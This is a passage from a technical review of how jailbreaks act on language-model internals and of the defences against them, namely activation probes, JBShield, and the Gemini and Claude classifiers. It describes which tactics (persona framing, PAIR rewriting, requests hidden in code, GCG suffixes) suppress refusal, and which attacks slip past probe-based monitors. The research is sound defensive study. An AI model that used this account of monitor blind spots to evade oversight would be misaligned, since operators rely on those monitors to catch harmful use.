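The first two columns show another problem with inferring a model's internals from its replies. Both columns come from the same model, and only the content filter around it differs. Loosening the filter raised the first combination's score from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing how the model represents the request.

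### Why a combined prompt need not have combined effects

Even testing all four conditions (neither tactic, each alone, and both together) would not show how the tactics act inside the model. For example, role-play and a ban on refusal phrases might each lower the activation along the refusal direction, but only together lower it enough to stop the model from refusing. The prompt would then combine two tactics that act on the same internal direction.

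Conversely, a single tactic, such as hiding a request in computer code, could lower both the harm signal and the refusal signal. A tactic might also lower neither. For example, an instruction to begin the reply agreeably might raise the probability of "Sure" above that of "I'm sorry" without weakening the refusal signal.

Tactics can also interact through the text of the prompt. For example, a role-play scene justifies an odd rule about wording that might look arbitrary on its own. Only measurements inside the model can distinguish this kind of interaction from one between internal directions.

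### Three patterns on two signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured how three types of jailbreak affect the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the same token Zhao and colleagues used for it, then measured how far successful jailbreak prompts extended along each one.

| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
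|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive |
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active |
| Request hidden in code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result fits the competing objectives explanation, because the model represents the harm but not the need to refuse. The code result fits mismatched generalisation, because those prompts look much like harmless ones. Chua and colleagues report similar patterns on Qwen2.5 7B.

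PAIR prompts activated the refusal direction, yet the model answered them. This doesn't fit the paper's broader statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, and it means that strong activation of this direction isn't enough to produce a refusal. One possible reason is that the direction partly tracks style. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a set of terse instructions, and the harmless ones from a collection of chat conversations, so PAIR prompts might resemble the AdvBench prompts in ways unrelated to refusal.

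These results also depend on the layer. The table describes layer 27 of the model's 32, where the two directions are nearly at right angles. Around layer 12 they are almost the same, so no prompt could lower one there without lowering the other. Chua and colleagues report that the patterns hold across the layers where the directions separate, but those layers come late in the model. Korznikov and colleagues found signs that refusal has largely formed by then, so the readings could be effects of the model's decision to answer rather than causes of it.

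The comparison also covers only successful jailbreaks. If failed persona prompts show the same high harm reading and low refusal reading, the pattern doesn't explain why some persona prompts work.

The team then examined the replies, using a second pair of directions computed from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of a reply. While the model wrote harmful answers to persona and PAIR prompts, both the harm and the refusal readings were high, much as they were for other harmful text. Both readings were weaker for answers to the code prompts. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, but too late to change its response, and they build a training method on this idea. The readings may be somewhat inflated, because the team measured each type of prompt at the token where its signal peaked. The strong refusal reading during a harmful answer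 is a second case in which the reading does not match the model's behaviour.

### Which jailbreaks change the harm judgement

Zhao and colleagues had asked a similar question about jailbreaks that use added strings of characters, persuasive rewording or ready-made templates. They gave each prompt a harm score and a refusal score by comparing it with group averages, as in their study of the models' mistakes, and averaged both scores over all layers.

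Added strings and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion sometimes pushed the harm score below zero, so the model seemed to represent the request as harmless. The table shows how often each happened in the paper's test of the harm score as a detector. It gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that still had a positive harm score.

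| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |

Added strings almost never changed the harm judgement. Persuasion changed it in a quarter to over half of cases. Templates did not change it on either Llama model, but they reversed it almost half the time on Qwen2, more often than persuasion did. The effect of a tactic therefore depends on the model, and a list of jailbreaks that change the harm judgement in one model family can't be assumed to apply to another.

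The two papers' findings are consistent where they overlap. PAIR and persuasion both reword the request, and both can lower the harm signal. Persona prompts are a kind of template, and on Llama models they leave the harm signal in place. But both papers only observe activations, and neither tests whether restoring a changed signal makes the model refuse. A lowered signal could therefore be a side effect of a jailbreak that works in some other way.

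### Features that jailbreaks hold down

A direction summarises many features, and a jailbreak might act on only some of them. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, the October 2026 paper mentioned earlier, Swain and Dutta looked at single features in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Their features come from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Each feature f has an encoder direction e_f, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction d_f, which it writes to the residual stream x. Its activation is

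a_f = σ(e_f·x)

where σ sets weak values to zero. If an earlier feature s writes along a direction that points against e_f, then s tends to keep f quiet. The total suppression of f is

γ_f = Σ |d_s·e_f| a_s

summed over the active features s for which d_s·e_f is clearly negative.

Swain and Dutta used PAIR to rewrite refused requests until the model answered, then compared the same features on the original and rewritten prompts. Of the ten features they tested on Qwen3 8B, six lost 18% to 60% of their activation, while their suppression rose by a factor of 1.9 to 3.3. The activation of the other four rose by 8% to 16%.

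The link between suppression and activation looks strong in the three chat models. Suppression rose for 19 of the 20 features that became less active, but for only 2 of the 10 that became more active. The link was much weaker in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has no chat training. Suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features there, but only three became less active on the prompt. Some of the others are active mainly while the model writes its response, and measuring activation on the prompt would miss that activity.

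These figures don't prove suppression, for two reasons. First, the paper measures drive by e_f·x, but x already includes everything the suppressing features wrote, so e_f·x must fall whether suppression grew stronger or drive grew weaker. Second, the paper treats these as rival explanations for a drop in activation, but the rewritten prompt may have both raised a feature's negative input and cut its positive input. Summing the positive and negative contributions separately would show how much each one matters.

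The other problem is that, for each feature, the team selected refused prompts on which that feature was most active. A feature at its peak on one prompt will usually be less active on another, so some of the drop would probably appear with any rewording. The rewrites that failed to jailbreak the model, which were 321 of the 503 attempts on Gemma 2 2B, would make a good comparison.

### A needed feature that the attack leaves alone

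In Gemma 3 4B, zeroing one feature flipped 82.5% of refusals, more than zeroing any other feature tested on that model. Yet when PAIR jailbroke the model, this feature's activation rose by 16% and its suppression fell slightly. PAIR therefore got past refusal without lowering a feature that most refusals depended on.

Ablation experiments find components that refusal depends on, but they can't show by themselves how a prompt jailbreak works. The prompt may act on different components, or on later ones that use the same signal. Likewise, if removing four directions together defeats refusal, a combined prompt that also defeats refusal may not have affected any of them.

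The features that PAIR suppresses are not simple refusal signals either. On Qwen3 8B, those that ranked highest on the paper's combined measure of drive, suppression and effect on refusal write to the residual stream in a direction away from refusal and towards jailbreaks. This direction suggests that lowering them should help the model refuse, but zeroing them makes it refuse less, perhaps because later layers transform what they write.

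Swain and Dutta also tried to cause the suppression directly by leaving a refused prompt unchanged and amplifying the features that suppress a given safety feature. At the greatest strength, this cut the safety feature's activation by 42% on average and flipped 29% of the refusals. Amplifying random active features from the same layers cut activation by 6% and flipped 5%. This is good evidence that the suppressing features can weaken refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so through that safety feature, because amplifying a feature changes everything downstream that depends on it. To isolate that path, the researchers would have to amplify the suppressing features while holding the safety feature at its original level.

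### Do different jailbreaks rely on different features?

If every jailbreak lowered the same internal signal, a classifier trained to predict the success of some jailbreaks should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, using 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activation at the prompt's last token whether the attempt would succeed.

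The probes' accuracy on attack methods seen in training was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack often fell below chance, and the average was usually under 70%. The exception was Ministral 8B, whose probes transferred consistently better. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

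That may be right, but poor transfer could also come from what the probes learned. Success rates varied greatly between attacks, with a median of 26% on Ministral and a best of more than 90%. A probe could predict success fairly well just by recognising which attack a prompt uses, but that would not help with attacks missing from its training data. So even with poor transfer, all the jailbreaks might end in the same drop in the refusal signal. Training and testing probes within each attack method, on requests where it sometimes works and sometimes fails, would remove this shortcut.

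The paper also claims that the relevant features are non-linear, meaning that no single direction captures them. Part of the evidence is that non-linear probes transfer better between layers than linear probes do. Their average gain was small, from 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points depending on the model, but more of them reached high accuracy on other layers.

The other part comes from interventions in which Kirch and colleagues used the probes to push activations towards or away from compliance. The non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, and the strongest interventions nearly doubled attack success. However, the team searched 24 combinations of settings in each direction for the non-linear probes and only 5 strengths for the linear ones. They also tested the interventions on plain harmful requests without a jailbreak. The interventions show that the features can affect compliance,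 but not that a particular jailbreak works by changing them.

### A suffix aimed at one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues first chose an internal direction, then searched for text that lowers the reading along it. They wanted to know whether prompts can reach the independent refusal directions at all, since a direction found by optimisation might lie in a region of activation space that no text activates. They used GCG, the automated search for strings of characters, and added a term to its objective that rewards a lower reading along the first direction they had found to be independent of the standard refusal direction.

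The search found strings that greatly reduced the reading along this direction on harmful requests, and the resulting prompts succeeded 36% of the time. Ablating the direction directly had a similar success rate, but this similarity doesn't establish that the reduced reading accounts for all of the prompts' success.

The experiment can't support that step, because the search also rewarded strings that made an agreeable answer more likely, as GCG normally does, and this may explain some of the successes. The published result shows the reading along the independent direction but not along the standard one, where it may also have fallen. It would help to test two more strings, one trained only to produce the agreeable answer and one trained only to lower the reading along the independent direction.

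### Restoring the signals one at a time

None of this evidence shows which internal changes cause the model to answer a jailbreak prompt. A mediation test would show whether a particular signal matters. It keeps the jailbreak prompt fixed, sets that signal back to its level on the plain request, and checks whether the model refuses again.

For a direction r, let m be the reading on the plain request. The restored activation is

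x' = x + (m − x·r)r

In the earlier two-number example, r is (0.6, 0.8) and the plain harmful request (10, 5) has a reading of 10. Suppose the jailbreak version is (6, −2), with a reading of 2. Restoring the reading to 10 means adding 8r, which gives (10.8, 4.4). The part at right angles to r does not change. If two directions overlap, restoring the reading on one shifts the reading on the other, so restoring both requires solving for them together.

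With a harm signal and a refusal signal, the test again has four conditions. The table gives invented refusal rates for a jailbreak that works 95% of the time.

| How the jailbreak works | Nothing restored | Harm restored | Refusal restored | Both restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers only the refusal signal | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Lowers only the harm signal | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| Lowers both, and refusal needs both | 5% | 8% | 8% | 90% |
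| Lowers both, and either one can cause refusal | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Lowers the harm signal, which feeds the refusal signal | 5% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Works by another route | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The patterns in *HARC* predict that restoring the refusal signal would undo the effect of a persona prompt, and that restoring the harm signal would undo the effect of a PAIR prompt. The code prompts could fit any of the three rows in which both signals fall. Two of those rows are identical, but restoring the harm signal while holding the refusal signal at its lowered level would separate them. The model should then refuse if either signal alone is enough, and answer if the harm signal works only through the refusal signal.

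The same method could determine what a combined prompt does. Suppose two tactics fail separately but work together. If both lower the refusal signal, restoring that signal should bring back refusal, and restoring the harm signal should have no effect. If one lowers the harm signal and the other lowers the refusal signal, restoring either signal should bring back refusal, because it undoes one tactic and the other fails alone.

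A few controls are essential. Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse almost anything, so the restoration must stop at the plain request's level. The model should still answer a harmless request in the same jailbreak wrapper when the refusal direction is restored to that request's level without the wrapper. Changes of the same size along random directions should not bring refusal back. The plain and jailbreak prompts differ in length and wording, so readings are easiest to compare at the formatting tokens, which are the same in both. The harm signal is harder to compare because Zhao and colleagues found it most clearly at the end of the instruction, where the jailbreak's own text may be.

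### How close existing studies come

In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Swain and Dutta kept the jailbreak prompt fixed and reset one feature at a time to its activation on the original request. Refusal returned in 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). The rate for individual features ranged from 0% to 30%.

This result is hard to interpret. Only three of the ten features had lost activation on the jailbreak prompts, and restoring those three brought back refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The highest rate, 30%, came from restoring a feature whose average activation had risen from 1.3 to 24.3. Restoring this feature means lowering it, so the effect can't be the recovery of a suppressed safety signal unless the feature behaves differently while the model writes its reply. Some of the 27 reversals could also be labelling noise, because this model tends to refuse by deflecting or echoing the prompt, and pairs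 of judges agreed on only 86% to 91% of the labels for its refused requests. The paper doesn't report how often restoring random features brings back refusal.

Swain and Dutta infer that refusal depends on several features together, so that losing any one can break it and restoring only one can't repair it (the third row of the table). In the backup account of Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, one surviving feature can maintain refusal, so restoring one should often be enough. But the low rates at which restoring a single feature brings back refusal fit the last row equally well, in which the jailbreak works by another route. Restoring the features together would distinguish between these two explanations. In earlier work that Swain and Dutta cite, restoring a small set of neurons recovered safe behaviour, so restoring the features together might do the same.

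Other studies carried out parts of the test. Reblitz-Richardson used swaps between matched requests to test the link from harm to refusal, but on ordinary prompts. Yeo and colleagues lowered signals under altered prompts but did not restore those signals. Peng and colleagues did not check whether their prompts acted through the interactions they had measured inside the model.

The six suppressed features in Qwen3 8B would be a good starting point because that model has chat training and its refusals are easier to label. If restoring all six brings back refusal far more often than restoring each one separately would predict, PAIR works by disrupting several features at once. If refusal does not return, their loss of activation is probably a by-product of PAIR's rewriting of the prompt.

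## Monitoring internal activations for jailbreaks

A prompt that stops a model from refusing may still leave signs of harm in its activations. The model's operator can detect those signs and block the reply. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published results on such monitors for their own commercial models.

### From activations to a flag

The usual monitor is a probe like the ones researchers use to study refusal, trained on the activations of conversations labelled harmful or harmless. It scores each new activation and flags any that score above a chosen threshold. The system can then block the reply or send the conversation for a closer check. With a higher threshold, the monitor flags fewer harmless conversations but misses more attacks. The model has already computed the activations, so reading them adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026),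 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

The jailbreaks a probe can catch depend on which signals it reads. The table gives invented readings that follow the patterns Chua and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. One monitor flags a prompt if its refusal reading is above 5, and the other flags it if either reading is above 5.

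| Prompt | Harm reading | Refusal reading | Refusal monitor | Monitor of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 9 | 8 | Flag | Flag |
| Ordinary harmless request | 1 | 1 | No flag | No flag |
| Persona jailbreak | 8 | 2 | Missed | Flag |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 2 | 7 | Flag | Flag |
| Harmful request hidden in code | 2 | 2 | Missed | Missed |
| Harmless request that sounds bad | 1 | 7 | False alarm | False alarm |

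The refusal monitor misses the persona prompt because the jailbreak has lowered the refusal signal. The harm signal alone is enough to catch that prompt. Adding the refusal signal to a harm monitor catches the PAIR prompt, but also causes the false alarm in the last row. If each signal independently caused false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, a monitor that flags a prompt when either signal is high would have a false alarm rate of almost 2%. Requiring both signals to be high would reduce false alarms, but would miss the persona prompt.

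### Detection from the harmfulness signal

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm score into a detector called Latent Guard, which flags any request with a positive score. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to screen prompts.

Latent Guard's largest advantage was on persuasive rewordings. It caught at least 42% of these, compared with at most 18% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard did better on jailbreak templates that had worked on Qwen2 7B, catching 91.4% while Latent Guard caught about half. Latent Guard flagged 0% to 21.5% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, while Llama Guard flagged 16% to 50%.

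Latent Guard was less reliable on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts that differ from its examples:

| Detector | Safe prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.4% | 47.2% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 7B | 19.9% | 34.0% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 3 8B | 16.5% | 31.7% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 7B | 64.7% | 72.7% |

On a second unfamiliar collection, from OpenAI, the Llama 2 version caught 80% to 94% of each category of unsafe text, and the other two caught 20% to 53%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 generalises better because its harm directions for different categories are more alike. A simpler explanation, based on the ToxicChat results, is that the Llama 2 version flags too much of everything. The OpenAI results can't rule this out because they cover only unsafe text. Adding about 50 harmful examples from the new collection raised the other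 two versions' detection rates to 83% to 96%, again with no false-alarm rate given.

### Looking for two concepts at once

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two concepts together. The "toxic" concept is the main direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" concept is the main direction that separates jailbreak prompts from plain harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, the words most closely associated with the jailbreak concept included "sure" and "yes" for several attacks, so this concept seems partly to represent a push towards agreeing.

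For each new prompt, the detector computes two scores, each at the layer where the relevant groups of prompts differ most:

toxic score = cos(x − harmless average, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(x − harmful average, jailbreak direction)

The detector flags a prompt only if its toxic score and jailbreak score both exceed their thresholds. A plain harmful request should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score, so the detector leaves it for the model to refuse. A harmless role-play should have the reverse, so the detector doesn't flag it either.

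In tests against nine attacks on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, JBShield had a reported average accuracy of 0.95 and F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines the share of jailbreaks caught with the share of flags that are correct.

The reported accuracy is probably the share of jailbreaks caught. The team says that it used equal numbers of harmless and jailbreak prompts, so a detector that never raised a flag should have an accuracy of 0.5, but several rival detectors have an accuracy of zero. If so, JBShield flagged roughly 7% of harmless prompts. Its worst result would be for the Puzzler attack on Vicuna 13B, where it caught every jailbreak but had an F1 score of 0.75, which means that 40% of its flags were wrong.

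The averages also describe familiar attacks, because the team calibrated the detector on 30 examples of each attack before testing it on others of the same type. When they calibrated it on one attack and tested it on another, accuracy on Mistral 7B usually stayed above 0.84. The exception was Puzzler, which hides the request behind indirect clues. There the F1 score fell below 0.2, which the team said was probably due to false alarms. In a more realistic test, using prompts that people had shared online and that had jailbroken all five models, accuracy ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

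Zhang and colleagues also replaced the harmful requests in 850 role-play jailbreaks with harmless ones, which directly tests whether the toxic score tracks harm or only the role-play framing. JBShield wrongly flagged 3% of these prompts on Llama 2 7B, 7% on Llama 3 8B and 9% on Vicuna 7B, but 81% on both Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. On the last two models, the detector was evidently responding to the role-play, so its high detection rates there are weak evidence that the models recognise the harm.

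### Mistaking topic or style for harm

JBShield drew its harmless prompts for calibration and for the main test from the same collection of simple instructions, which probably makes its false-alarm rate look too low. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this effect with a probe on a middle layer, which flagged 1.8% of the harmless collection used to set its threshold but 26% of the harmless prompts in a safety benchmark. The probe caught 89% of plain harmful requests but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack, which adjusts to the defence.

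A second probe, on an early layer, separated two harmless collections better than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. It ranked a random pair of prompts correctly 87% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, compared with 50% for guessing in either case. Early layers may therefore separate prompts by topic or style. This weakens the conclusion in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) that models encode hostile intent soon after reading a prompt, because that conclusion rests on how easily jailbreak and harmless prompts separate in early layers.

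*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) identifies a similar shortcut in probes for prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The probes partly tracked how far the conversation had gone and how much text the agent had just read. Training them on harmless runs of the same tasks mostly fixed this in familiar applications. In new applications, false alarms stayed lower, but the share of attacks caught depended on the model and the threshold. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) uses a related check for attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply, pairing each supplied beginning with harmless questions and counting how often the probe still flags them.

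### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash while the model processes the prompt.

Long prompts were a particular problem. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, so a short harmful passage in a long document may have little effect on the average. If 100 tokens score 10 and the other 9,900 score −1, the average is −0.89, which looks harmless. Taking the highest token score instead would find the passage, but a longer text is also more likely to contain a stray high score. One probe of this type flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned are informative, and uses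 the highest average as its score.

The table compares error rates for the simplest probe, the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompts.

| Test | Simplest probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
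| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probes' training data included no long prompts, known jailbreaks or attacks rewritten as stories, so those rows show how well the probes handle unfamiliar inputs. The selected probe performed well on long attacks and known jailbreaks but missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. False-alarm rates on ordinary requests are low partly because the team weighted each false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack when setting the threshold.

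Since the probe and Flash have different weaknesses, the team combined them. The probe classifies cases with very high or very low scores and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. One combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since deployed probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that deployment but give no error rates from live use.

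### Probes for Claude

Anthropic's system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads all the model's layers and keeps scoring while the model writes its reply. Scoring during the reply matters for prompts that hide a harmful request, because the harm may become clear only once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues found that Llama represents harmful content as it writes, which also suggests scoring during the reply.

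Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't flag a conversation. If one token scores 20 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −0.6, which is below a threshold of zero. They also weighted training towards the tokens with the highest scores. Without this weighting, training would push the probe to give high scores to the harmless opening of any conversation that later turned harmful.

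The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task. The final score gives the two nearly equal weight:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On recorded jailbreak attempts, combining the probe with a text classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, so they probably make different mistakes. The team chose the weights for these comparisons on the test data, which overstates how well the combinations perform, but equal weights worked almost as well. The second stage also matters because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

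Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. In the table, a success is a single attack that got more than five answers with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Successes | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
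| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in robustness is much less certain. One success in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per thousand, a range that includes the rates of all three earlier systems. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series. No tester found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the final system, although outside experts had found such attacks on the version with two text classifiers. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the post presenting the system, Anthropic acknowledges that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

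The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on live traffic. It includes refusals of any real attacks, so the false-alarm rate can't be higher. JBShield appears to wrongly flag 7% of harmless prompts. A detector with that rate would block 70,000 conversations in every million if it acted alone. This could still be acceptable for a first stage, because a second classifier would clear most of the flags.

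### Combinations that a monitor could miss

Customers of a hosted model can't ablate directions or add vectors, so a monitor mainly has to handle the effects of their prompts on the activations. The most direct threat is a combination that bypasses refusal and also weakens the signal the probe measures. Persuasive rewording and requests hidden in code can weaken the harm signal in this way.

A combination could also work by shifting many signals slightly. Suppose a monitor checks ten independent signals separately, and each normally varies by about 1 around its average. A prompt that raises each one by 1 leaves all ten within their usual range. But their sum, which normally varies by about 3.2, rises by 10, so a monitor that added the signals would detect the attack. It would need training examples that show which signals move together. The results for Claude fit this reasoning, since the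 probe missed fewer attacks when it read every layer than when it read only some.

Attackers who know about an activation monitor can sometimes evade it. Kramár and colleagues say their own methods do little to stop attacks that adapt to the defence.

### Hosted models and open weights

A monitor can protect a hosted model because the operator runs both and can withhold replies. Someone who downloads open weights runs the model on their own machine. They can leave out the probe, which is separate software, and remove refusal directions without anyone checking the result. Nearly all the experiments with joint interventions used open models, so they fall into this second case.

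A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can still monitor its own customers. If it also lets them fine-tune the model, a harm probe may keep working after the model stops refusing. Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed the harm scores, although none of that fine-tuning was designed to lower them. Once the weights are public, any safeguard distributed with the model has to be built into the weights, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove it.

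## Editing activations and retraining to preserve refusal

Monitors block some of a model's replies without changing the model. Other defences change the model so that it keeps refusing under attack, either by correcting its activations each time it runs or by retraining its weights. Developers have mostly tested these defences against prompt jailbreaks. Few have tried removing a direction from the defended model, and even fewer have tried removing several at once.

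### Holding refusal features at a high value

The simplest correction is to amplify a refusal feature, the reverse of ablating it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refused a single weapons request. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. The team amplified candidates one at a time, chose the one that increased refusals most, and then held it at a fixed high value for every prompt.

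At the lower of two strengths, Phi-3 Mini refused 91% of the harmful requests in WildGuard, up from 58%. But it refused 41% of the harmless ones, up from 6%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.8 to 58.6. The higher strength raised refusals of harmful requests only to 96%, while refusals of harmless ones rose to 68%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 82.5% to 35.6% at that strength.

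Over-refusal doesn't explain the lower test scores, because the team found no refusals among the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the steered model simply picked option C far too often. Raising a feature for Western philosophy could damage the scores even more, so much of the problem probably comes from forcing any feature to a fixed high value. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trade-off. Its refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 60% to 80%, and its MMLU score fell from 68.0 to 59.1. (The paper also says that Llama refused 60.65% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of over-refusal. That is exactly its GSM8K score, so it is probably a copying error.)

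O'Brien and colleagues also raised two refusal features together, which completes the four conditions needed to test for an interaction. The last column of the table shows the result predicted by adding the separate effects in log-odds.

| Phi-3 Mini | Neither | First feature | Second feature | Both | Adding log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58% | 79% | 96% | 99% | 98% |
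| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 19% | 68% | 90% | 89% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 83% | 77% | 36% | 8% | 28% |

The refusal rates are almost exactly what two separate contributions to one score would produce. Those in the first row are too close to 100% to show much, but the second row could have revealed an interaction and did not. The loss in mathematics is larger than any of the three usual predictions, since adding the losses gives 30% and independent action gives 33%. On this model, the two features therefore interacted in their effect on mathematics but not in their effect on refusal.

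At much lower strengths, raising both features cut GCG's success rate from 54% to 8%. It lowered the MMLU score by 4.6 points and did not lower the GSM8K score. The team optimised the GCG strings against the unaltered model, so the attack couldn't adapt to the defence. They report no result for either feature alone at these strengths, so the second feature may have added nothing.

### Restoring what a jailbreak lowers

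*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, presents a more selective method called CC-Delta. It chooses features that change when a request is placed inside a jailbreak, whereas O'Brien and colleagues chose features that were active during a refusal.

The method starts from 2,020 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair is a harmful request, and the other contains the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak template. CC-Delta averages each SAE feature over the words of the request and ignores the rest of the template. For feature i, it then computes

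Δ_i = average over all pairs of (activation on the request alone − activation on the same words inside the jailbreak)

CC-Delta discards any feature that changes in more than 95% of pairs, because such a feature probably reflects the format of the templates. It tests whether each remaining feature consistently rises or falls, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test with a correction for testing tens of thousands of features. It ranks the features that pass by the size of their typical change relative to the spread of that change. While the model runs, CC-Delta adds αΔ_i to each of the top n features, where α sets the strength. It then decodes the result and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

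Suppose a feature's activation averages 10 on plain requests and 2 in jailbreaks. The difference, Δ, is 8, so with α = 0.5 the method adds 4 to the activation. It also adds 4 on harmless prompts, because it doesn't check whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

Assogba and colleagues found that effective protection often required tens to hundreds of features. That looks like a large joint intervention, but an SAE's decoder simply adds up the directions of its features. For fixed settings, the whole edit therefore equals

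x' = x + v

where v is a single vector computed in advance. If the features interact, they do so in later layers. This makes the defence very cheap to run, but it also means that anyone with white-box access could undo it by leaving out one addition.

The team tested four models on twelve fixed attacks and on PAIR. Five of the twelve supplied the training pairs, and the other seven were not used for training. Safety in the table is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score (as a percentage) over the twelve fixed attacks. For simple steering and CC-Delta, the table shows the safest setting that lowered MMLU, instruction-following, and the fluency of replies to harmful requests by no more than 10 points each. Simple steering adds the average difference between plain and jailbreak prompts without using an SAE.

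| Model | No defence | Written safety reminder | Simple steering | CC-Delta | Separate filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta improved safety on all four models, but only modestly at this limit. On Llama, a written reminder to behave responsibly did better, with no measurable downside. Screening prompts with OpenAI's moderation service did better than CC-Delta on every model, although the team didn't count any harmless prompts the service might have blocked.

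The advantage over simple steering was clearer on attacks that were new to the method. CC-Delta had the better trade-off on all four models there, whereas simple steering did better on Gemma 2 9B against the familiar attacks. PAIR was much harder to stop:

| Model | No defence | CC-Delta, 10-point limit | CC-Delta, 25-point limit | Simple steering, 25-point limit | Separate filter on replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
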